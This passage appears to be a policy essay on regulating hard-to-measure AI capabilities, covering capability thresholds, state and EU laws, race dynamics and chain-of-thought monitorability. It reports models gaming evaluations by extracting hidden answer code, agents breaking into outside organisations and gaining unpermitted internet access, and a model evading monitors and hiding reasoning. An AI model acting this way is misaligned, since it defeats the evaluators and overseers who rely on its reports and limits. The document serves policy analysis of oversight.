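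Suppose a legislature bans large models that make AI research at least 1.5 times as fast. In one laboratory, researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and a new model makes them ten times faster at it. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 + 4 = 64, so the research is 1.56 times as fast and the model is illegal. In another laboratory, coding takes up only 20% of the time. The same project would take 80 + 2 = 82 hours there, which is 1.22 times as fast, so the same model is legal. The legislature could specify a standard laboratory for the test, but the result would then be a poor guide to how much the model speeds up research elsewhere.

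The most serious difference is timing. Courts have worked out the meaning of fraud over centuries, mostly in cases that began after somebody had lost money, and a fraudster can often repay at least some of it. MacAskill wants to prevent a dangerous model from existing, so judges who learned what "meaningfully" meant from their first few cases might learn it too late. Supervisors inside the company could act sooner, but they would need a way to test the model during training.

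### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

Older AI systems that did one thing were easier to regulate. A bank might use a model to predict which borrowers will repay their loans. The model's developers can test it on past loans left out of the training data and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) identify three reasons such tests are dependable: evaluators know what the model is for, they know what kinds of input it will receive, and different evaluators can repeat the test and get the same result.

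General-purpose models lack all three. Developers first train a language model to predict missing or upcoming words, which isn't what anyone wants to use it for. People then use it to write children's stories, draft contracts and find bugs, so no test can cover everything it will do. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, using sample tasks that often differ from the ones people give the model. A new prompt or a little fine-tuning can also change how well the model performs, even on what seems to be the same task.

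Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should usually target the uses and consequences of AI rather than its technical features. Their example is European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted those made with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops had commercially desirable traits and fell outside the law, but may be at least as risky as the crops it covered. AI developers might respond in the same way to a law that named a training method.

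This is good advice for most uses of AI, and it would spare regulators from having to sort abilities into measurable and hard-to-measure ones. A medical regulator could ask whether a diagnostic system helps patients and ignore the model's other abilities. But a developer can use a model internally for AI research before it sells anything, and the first visible consequence might be a catastrophe. Wang and colleagues would accept technical measures where regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe and plausible and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Automated AI research is a strong candidate for this exception, so a regulator would still have to test the model.

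### Abilities that appear after the test

Even an accurate test can go out of date while the model stays the same. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) examine "model-level governance", in which developers assess a model's abilities, usually before release, and choose safeguards to match. This works best if training determines those abilities, but they describe three ways people can increase what a model can do after its developer has finished training it.

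| Source of the gain | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The model uses more computation on each task | A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini |
| Systems | Engineers build tools and other software around the model | Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw |
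| Assets | Someone combines the model with data or equipment that its developer doesn't have | A government could add classified data on pathogens |

Some of these gains are large. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. The gains also cost little compared with training a new model, and once somebody publishes a good design for the software around a model, anyone can copy it.

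A legal finding that a model lacks a banned ability would therefore hold only for the software and budget that the evaluators used. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time, instead of looking for the most it could ever do. A regulator could then require, for example, that a team with $1 million and six months couldn't make the model run a research programme. Evaluators could attempt this with the same money and time, but their failure wouldn't prove that a more skilled team would fail.

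Goemans and colleagues also want regulators to look beyond the model to companies that build powerful systems on other companies' models, developers' internal risk management, and cloud providers. Nine of the 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if governments moved some responsibility from model developers to other businesses. But they want these measures to add to model testing rather than replace it, and they acknowledge that monitoring cloud customers faces large legal and technical obstacles. They also consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any software around it can achieve. Big Sleep, for instance, used a model at or near the frontier. The objection is a good reason to keep testing models, but a law that relied on the results should require new tests as better tools appear.

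### One model, three time horizons

Software engineering is one of the most measurable AI capabilities, but evaluators still struggle to score a model's ability with a single number. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

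If a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed one would depend on how evaluators treated the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Estimate above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
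| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | Yes |

The legislature could write one of these methods into the law, but each has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly scores lower, so a developer who wants to avoid the licence has less reason to train the cheating out. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for finding the answer instead of working it out. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left on several of the most informative long tasks.

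The law would also have to assign the burden of proof. Under METR's usual method, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore fall outside the rule if the regulator had to show that the figure is above 24, but would need a licence if the developer had to show that it is below 24. Even with the estimate of 71 hours, the regulator couldn't prove its case, because that estimate's interval starts at 13. For a dangerous ability, a legislature would do better to put the burden on the developer, which would then have a reason to pay for more precise tests.

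METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on expert judgement, which a numerical threshold was supposed to replace. METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish. It reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A licensing law would need evaluators who could publish without the developer's permission.

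The software around a model can also determine whether a rule covers it. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with the evaluators' standard software and 95% with software its developer built for it. A rule that applied from 80% would cover the model only in the second case. The lower score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because evaluators can run all of them with the same software. A safety regulator should pay more attention to the higher score, because it is better evidence of what the model can do with good supporting software.

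The test may also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers have often used to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Bad tests lower scores and earlier exposure raises them, so a regulator couldn't correct for both by moving the threshold. If a legislature had written this benchmark into a statute, officials might still have to enforce it after OpenAI declared it useless for measuring coding ability.

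A dependable legal test would have to be detailed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what evaluators should specify, including the exact version of the model, the tools it can use, and its compute budget. Legislators can't sensibly fix all this for years ahead. They could instead define the dangerous ability in general terms and have an agency publish a detailed test, which it would revise regularly. This would also avoid confusing the quality an evaluator cares about with the metric that stands in for it, a mistake Carro and colleagues warn about. If the metric is the legal definition, a regulator can't act against a model that clearly has the ability but scores low on the metric.

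### What existing laws measure

Legislators have mostly avoided these difficulties by using other criteria to decide which developers a law covers.

| Law | What brings a developer under it | How outsiders check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | A presumption based on training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
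| Illinois, SB 315 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | An independent auditor checks compliance every year |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same compute and revenue figures | A state office receives reports of incidents and risk assessments |
| California, SB 813 | Nothing, since developers choose whether to use it | State-designated organisations can offer assessments |

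The European Union's AI Act comes closest to defining a capability. It applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition compares models with one another but doesn't identify any particular ability, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate other models on grounds that include benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

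In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For hard-to-measure abilities, the power to evaluate is more useful than the compute threshold, because officials who see a strange result can investigate it. Their conclusions will still be limited by the quality of the available tests and experts.

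Illinois passed its AI safety law in 2026, after California and New York had passed theirs. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first of these state laws to require a yearly independent audit. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

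The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses compute to define a frontier model, and capabilities come in through its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

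- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, has almost the same definition. Both laws therefore cover at least one hard-to-measure ability, evading human control, since a model that could do this might behave perfectly in every test. Neither definition mentions automated AI research.

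However, neither law sets a threshold for these abilities. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own thresholds, and in Illinois the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to run three tests for evading control and to add safeguards if a model fails any of them. The auditor can confirm from internal records that employees ran the tests and acted on the results. But the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the tests were good, so a developer with excellent records could get a clean report even if all three tests were poor.

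Both states also require developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The report is usually due within 72 hours, and isn't required if the deception occurred in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This comes close to a legal definition of scheming, but developers can report only the deception they notice.

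A state office that received no reports for a year still wouldn't know whether the models were safer or better at hiding misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected it, since this suggested OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators can't rule this out by testing a model before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

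Both laws contain a rule like MacAskill's fraud rule. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them in good faith and the statements were reasonable in the circumstances. Because this rule covers a company's claims rather than its model's capabilities, prosecutors can check for violations by comparing public statements with internal records. The rule discourages developers from hiding evidence but doesn't make them better at interpreting it. A company that hid a failed test for scheming could be prosecuted, but probably not one whose researchers sincerely and reasonably relied on ten studies that all shared the same false assumption.

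The penalties in New York are also small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for the main duties to apply, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

One minor provision helps alignment research. Illinois doesn't count sharing a model with outsiders as deployment if the developer does so mainly to let them study or evaluate it. A company can therefore share an unreleased model with safety researchers without first publishing the report that a public release requires.

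California has gone furthest in trying to improve the people who test AI rather than the legal definitions. On 9 September 2026, its governor signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

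This approach suits hard-to-measure abilities quite well, because auditors can change their methods without waiting for a new statute. But SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can take an audit into account but doesn't have to accept its conclusion. The legislature narrowed the definition of an audit. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, also included an assessment of a model against an advanced safety standard, which was the part closest to judging whether the model is safe. The final definition covers only the internal controls, processes and systems that a developer needs to comply with state law, which auditors can check more easily.

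### When a developer tracks only measurable risks

Illinois and New York leave developers to set their own thresholds, so companies' choices about which risks to track now have legal consequences. OpenAI makes these choices in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. An April 2025 revision made measurability one of five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk also had to be plausible, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. To count as measurable, a risk needed capability tests that closely followed the potential for severe harm.

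Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI gave each area a High and a Critical threshold and tied safeguards to those thresholds. It listed five others for further research: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI planned to develop better tests for these five, but they had no thresholds, so no test result would automatically require stronger safeguards.

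A risk could be on the research list for failing any of the criteria, so measurability doesn't explain every case. It plausibly explains why sandbagging is on the list, because a model that was very good at sandbagging could also hide that ability from evaluators. As a result, some of the abilities that would make safety tests untrustworthy have weaker rules than the abilities those tests measure, although OpenAI can reasonably argue that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

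AI self-improvement qualified partly because OpenAI wrote a definition for it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. This is a fairly direct answer to the reader who asked Forethought for a bright line. The rate of progress is the easier criterion to measure, but it confirms the danger only after months of progress at that pace. Judging whether a model is a superhuman scientist could give an earlier warning, but it requires the expert judgement that the definition was supposed to replace.

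The tracked areas had not changed by July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in self-improvement. The tracked areas may change, since Axios reported in August that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

State law may also push OpenAI to do more about the risks on its research list. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to describe how they assess and manage the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight, whether or not they can measure its ability to do so. But a company might meet this requirement by describing its research plans.

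Legislators could ask for more without defining these abilities themselves. They could require each developer to publish a list of the dangerous abilities it can't yet measure, and to explain what evidence it relies on instead when deciding to release a model. Auditors could compare the list with internal records, and the ban on misleading statements would apply to it. A developer might keep its list short by not looking for new risks, so regulators should compare different companies' lists and ask about anything that only some of them mention.

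## Whether the preference can survive competition

A developer that openly lists the dangers it can't measure may still release its model if it expects a competitor to release one first. Competition puts much more pressure on some policies than on others. Customers already pay for code that runs and answers that prove correct, so a government that wants more of these measurable abilities has little to enforce. It has to intervene more if it wants developers to give up a profitable ability, or to work on one that few customers pay for, such as weighing safety evidence.

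Funding a neglected ability is easier than restricting a profitable one. A country that spends $1 billion on a neglected ability may also divert some researchers and chips to it, but its companies can keep competing in everything else. A company that gives up a profitable ability loses business to any rival that keeps it. Giving up automated AI research would be especially damaging, because that ability speeds up work on all of a company's other products.

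MacAskill nevertheless expects companies to obey his narrow ban, partly because, as he argues in his Forethought note, inspectors or whistleblowers would probably expose an offender. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 billion from permitted AI, or $70 billion if it also secretly automates its AI research, but nothing if it is caught. Cheating then earns more on average if the chance of getting caught is below about 29%. If secret automation would bring the total to $250 billion, that threshold rises to 80%.

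Automated AI research might be worth that much to a company, because it could bring the very rapid progress that MacAskill fears. Prison sentences would add to the deterrent, but inspectors would still need a good test for the banned ability.

### A race between two countries

Carlsmith examines the same problem between countries, which have no government above them. Two countries each decide whether to rush to build superintelligence. One of them believes the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds alone and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk falls to perhaps 10%.

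Carlsmith doesn't say how much the country values each outcome in which people survive, or how high the risk of extinction is if both rush. In an illustrative case, the country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70, and extinction at 0. If both rush in this case, the risk of extinction is 65% and each is equally likely to win, so survival is worth 70 on average.

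| What the countries do | Chance of survival × value of survival | Expected value to this country |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 90% × 70 | 63 |
| Only this country rushes | 50% × 100 | 50 |
| Only the rival rushes | 40% × 40 | 16 |
| Both rush | 35% × 70 | 24.5 |

If the rival holds back, this country does better by holding back too (63 against 50 for rushing). If the rival rushes, this country does better by rushing too (24.5 against 16 for holding back). When both countries reason this way, mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country would do better by rushing whatever the other did.

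With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that these expectations can be self-fulfilling. A government that announces that its rival is bound to race gives the rival a reason to do so.

Restraint also depends on how much each country fears the other. For mutual restraint to be stable, this condition has to hold:

90% × value of the shared world > 50% × value of the world it leads

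The shared world therefore has to be worth at least 56% as much as the one the country would lead. A government that saw no value in a rival's victory, and so valued a shared world at 50, would expect 45 from mutual restraint and 50 from rushing alone. It would face a true prisoner's dilemma, even though it took the risk of extinction seriously. In the original example, if a race between the two countries raised that risk above 77%, each would do better to hold back even if its rival rushed.

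Now suppose the rival puts the risk at only 5% if anyone rushes, and at zero if nobody does. If the first country holds back, the rival expects 95 from rushing and 70 from holding back. If the first country rushes, the rival expects 66.5 from rushing and 38 from holding back, so it rushes either way. The rival would gain only 3.5 more from an agreement in which both held back than from a race, and a small loss from delay would cancel that gain. Once the cautious country realises this, it rushes too, although it still believes the race carries a 65% risk of extinction.

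The two sides therefore need similar estimates of the risk, which is hard to measure and central to an overall safety assessment. Each can judge AI's benefits from revenue and benchmark scores, but no comparable score exists for the risk.

Enforcement can work without agreement about the danger. A penalty worth 30 on the same scale would make the sceptical rival hold back whatever the other country did. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because a national government can impose such penalties on all its companies at once. He would require safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. No institution can penalise countries in the same way, and he doubts that creating one would be desirable.

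The model also leaves out partial restraint. A developer that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. In a close race, this may allow very little time for safety work.

### Pauses in 2026

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic kept the option of pausing when it has such a lead. The change makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to rush, since holding back alone gives the worst result in the table. But it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest and developers have the least time for safety work.

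Developers did stop some work that summer, after their own models caused trouble. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw failures that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

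OpenAI made a larger sacrifice after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. *Path to Astra*, a later OpenAI post, says the run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It prioritised safety and alignment work in the move to more secure systems, so the slowdown slightly favoured that research.

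The pause has ended, but OpenAI is still paying for expanded monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. If the monitored work used $1 billion of computation, the monitoring would add about $200 million. By comparison, experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that investigating the attack had used $4 million to $15 million of computation. A rival that skips the monitoring saves money every month, so whether OpenAI keeps paying for it will be a better test of the company's restraint than the two-week pause in training was.

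On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic therefore had its own reasons to stop, so its pause is weak evidence that one company's restraint leads another to follow.

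On 20 September OpenAI began another pause, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This one covered training and internal use of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 during the pause, and Reuters reported the launch on 22 September.

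OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but kept one lasting restriction. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that its most advanced models now train without live internet access and practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI also said it had fixed the weaknesses it found during the pause. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

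Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. This delayed sales more than research, since by late November OpenAI was publishing measurements for GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model.

OpenAI did wait, at some expense, although some of the commenters who argued with Dai thought company leaders wouldn't do so even for problems they could see. But every stoppage followed a fault that anyone could understand, such as an agent breaking into another company. No developer announced a pause because its models were poor at philosophy or because its safety studies might share a false assumption. The stoppages lasted only days or weeks, so they are also weak evidence that a company would accept a year's delay.

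### What companies promised one another

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in a September essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026). According to a commentary on the essay, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, he is willing to withhold further scaling unilaterally when necessary but believes OpenAI can't solve the problem by itself.

Six days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this commitment and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied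 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Following Altman's pledge, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in the newsletter TheZvi, welcomes the choice but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. For example, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask the evaluators to remove confidential information from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can explain how any removals affect their conclusions.

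Even so, the arrangement supports hard-to-measure work. Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developer, whether they have tried to do so inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI gives up some secrecy and staff time to help, but it doesn't have to slow down. That probably made the promise easier to keep than Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of development, which has no agreed limit or timetable.

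On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI presents its agreements with evaluators as part of meeting its accord commitments.

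All six companies joined the accord, but they gave up little. An auditor may slow a release or embarrass a company, but none of the accord's main measures limits what a company can build, so even the sceptical player in the race model could sign it. The accord could still make later restraint easier if the auditors learn enough to bring the companies' estimates of risk closer together.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

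The September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping produced a plan for a channel through which the US and China could warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports one expert's view that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country.

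The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The most specific result was an agreement, reported by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

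Neither country gives up much with this promise, since both governments probably want to keep control of their own forces anyway. Bessent said the promise wouldn't affect their competition in AI, and that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries.

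Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump rejected any global regulation that would control or restrain superintelligence, which he described as almost entirely good. He acknowledged some dangers but did not say how large he thinks they are. If he thinks they are small, his position is much closer to the sceptical player's than to the cautious one's.

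The incident channel could still help. A government that receives credible reports of serious accidents may raise its estimate of the risk, and it may trust its rival more if it can see the rival reporting honestly. But Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

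### The cost of readable reasoning

Keeping a model's reasoning readable can make the model less efficient, so it is a more direct test of a preference for legibility than promises are. Readable reasoning began as a way to make models more capable. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a model has a limited number of layers in which to process each word. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model start again from the first layer and continue.

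As a side effect, this let people read the intermediate results. Monitoring them can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). At first, developers got more capability and better monitoring from the same technique, so they didn't have to choose between them.

OpenAI aims to keep a model's reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning to protect monitorability. A grader that gave lower scores to reasoning about cheating might teach the model to stop mentioning its plans while still carrying them out. But without grading the reasoning, the company can't directly reward a careful argument, penalise a bad plan, or encourage the model to reason in one language, as DeepSeek did with a reward.

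Following the rule also takes careful engineering. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several models it later released, though it found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about releasing these models. Without the disclosure, outsiders might not have known that OpenAI had broken its own rule.

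Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't protect it from other pressures. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists several, including rewards for shorter reasoning, larger models that rely less on written steps, and new designs that don't need them. Long reasoning uses more computation, so companies have a financial reason to shorten it.

GPT-6 Astra uses one such design. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that the model passes information through some of its layers more than once before writing the next word. Part of its reasoning therefore stays in numbers that people can't read. In some studies, such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation. If a rival can offer equally good answers at half the cost, a developer that keeps all its models' reasoning in writing has to charge more or accept lower profits.

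Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He later said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several safety experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

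OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that instructed it to, but OpenAI found no evidence that it was hiding coded messages in ordinary text.

OpenAI also rates Astra as better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. But weaker monitoring can produce the same result. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would halve. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests and most of the evidence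 of evasion comes from tests in which the model was asked to evade monitoring. Still, a company can't treat fewer flags as proof of better alignment while its monitoring is getting worse.

The new design may not be the main cause. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded half the time, Astra would succeed about 90% of the time. The article suggests this may be partly because smarter models write less down.

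Researchers at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its written reasoning. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. Ordinary progress would therefore make reasoning less readable even if every developer avoided the new design.

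The decline also led to a dispute inside OpenAI. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers who said they had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to preserve readable reasoning. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, are listed first on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The three think their dismissal was connected to this work. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

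OpenAI thus kept its rule about graders, apart from accidental violations, but the monitorability the rule was meant to protect declined. A company can check fairly easily whether a grader has access to the reasoning. It is much harder to establish whether the reasoning would reveal a dangerous plan, and that depends on many design decisions the rule doesn't cover.

Further training might restore some of the monitorability that models lose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. No monitor judges the reasoning, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. This training improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. A developer would still have to pay for the extra training, and customers can't easily tell whether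 a model's reasoning would have revealed a problem.

### A limit that every developer could measure

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a way for companies to share the costs of restraint. They would agree not to develop models past a common limit until they had met a specific monitoring goal, such as finding a successor to the methods that read written reasoning. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI uses its logarithm:

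log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. A model that scored about 0.76, a typical probability of 47%, began solving open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models. Pachocki expects other major abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, a typical probability of about 50%, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

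A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on training compute because it also accounts for algorithms that improve prediction. Perplexity would also vary with one of the causes of declining monitorability that OpenAI's researchers identified. But it misses much of what developers do after this first stage of training. TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

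Companies would also need a common test. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code, and perplexity is hard to compare between models that divide text into different pieces. An independent evaluator could write new test material and score every company's model the same way, but only if the companies gave it access to their models before they finished development.

Publishing the figures already puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, because competitors can see how quickly it is advancing. News reports named no other developer that had accepted the limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic, now a publicly traded company, or developers that publish their models' weights would agree to a limit. Developers might also disagree about where to set it, because those behind OpenAI might prefer a limit that lets them catch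 up, while OpenAI might prefer one it has almost reached.

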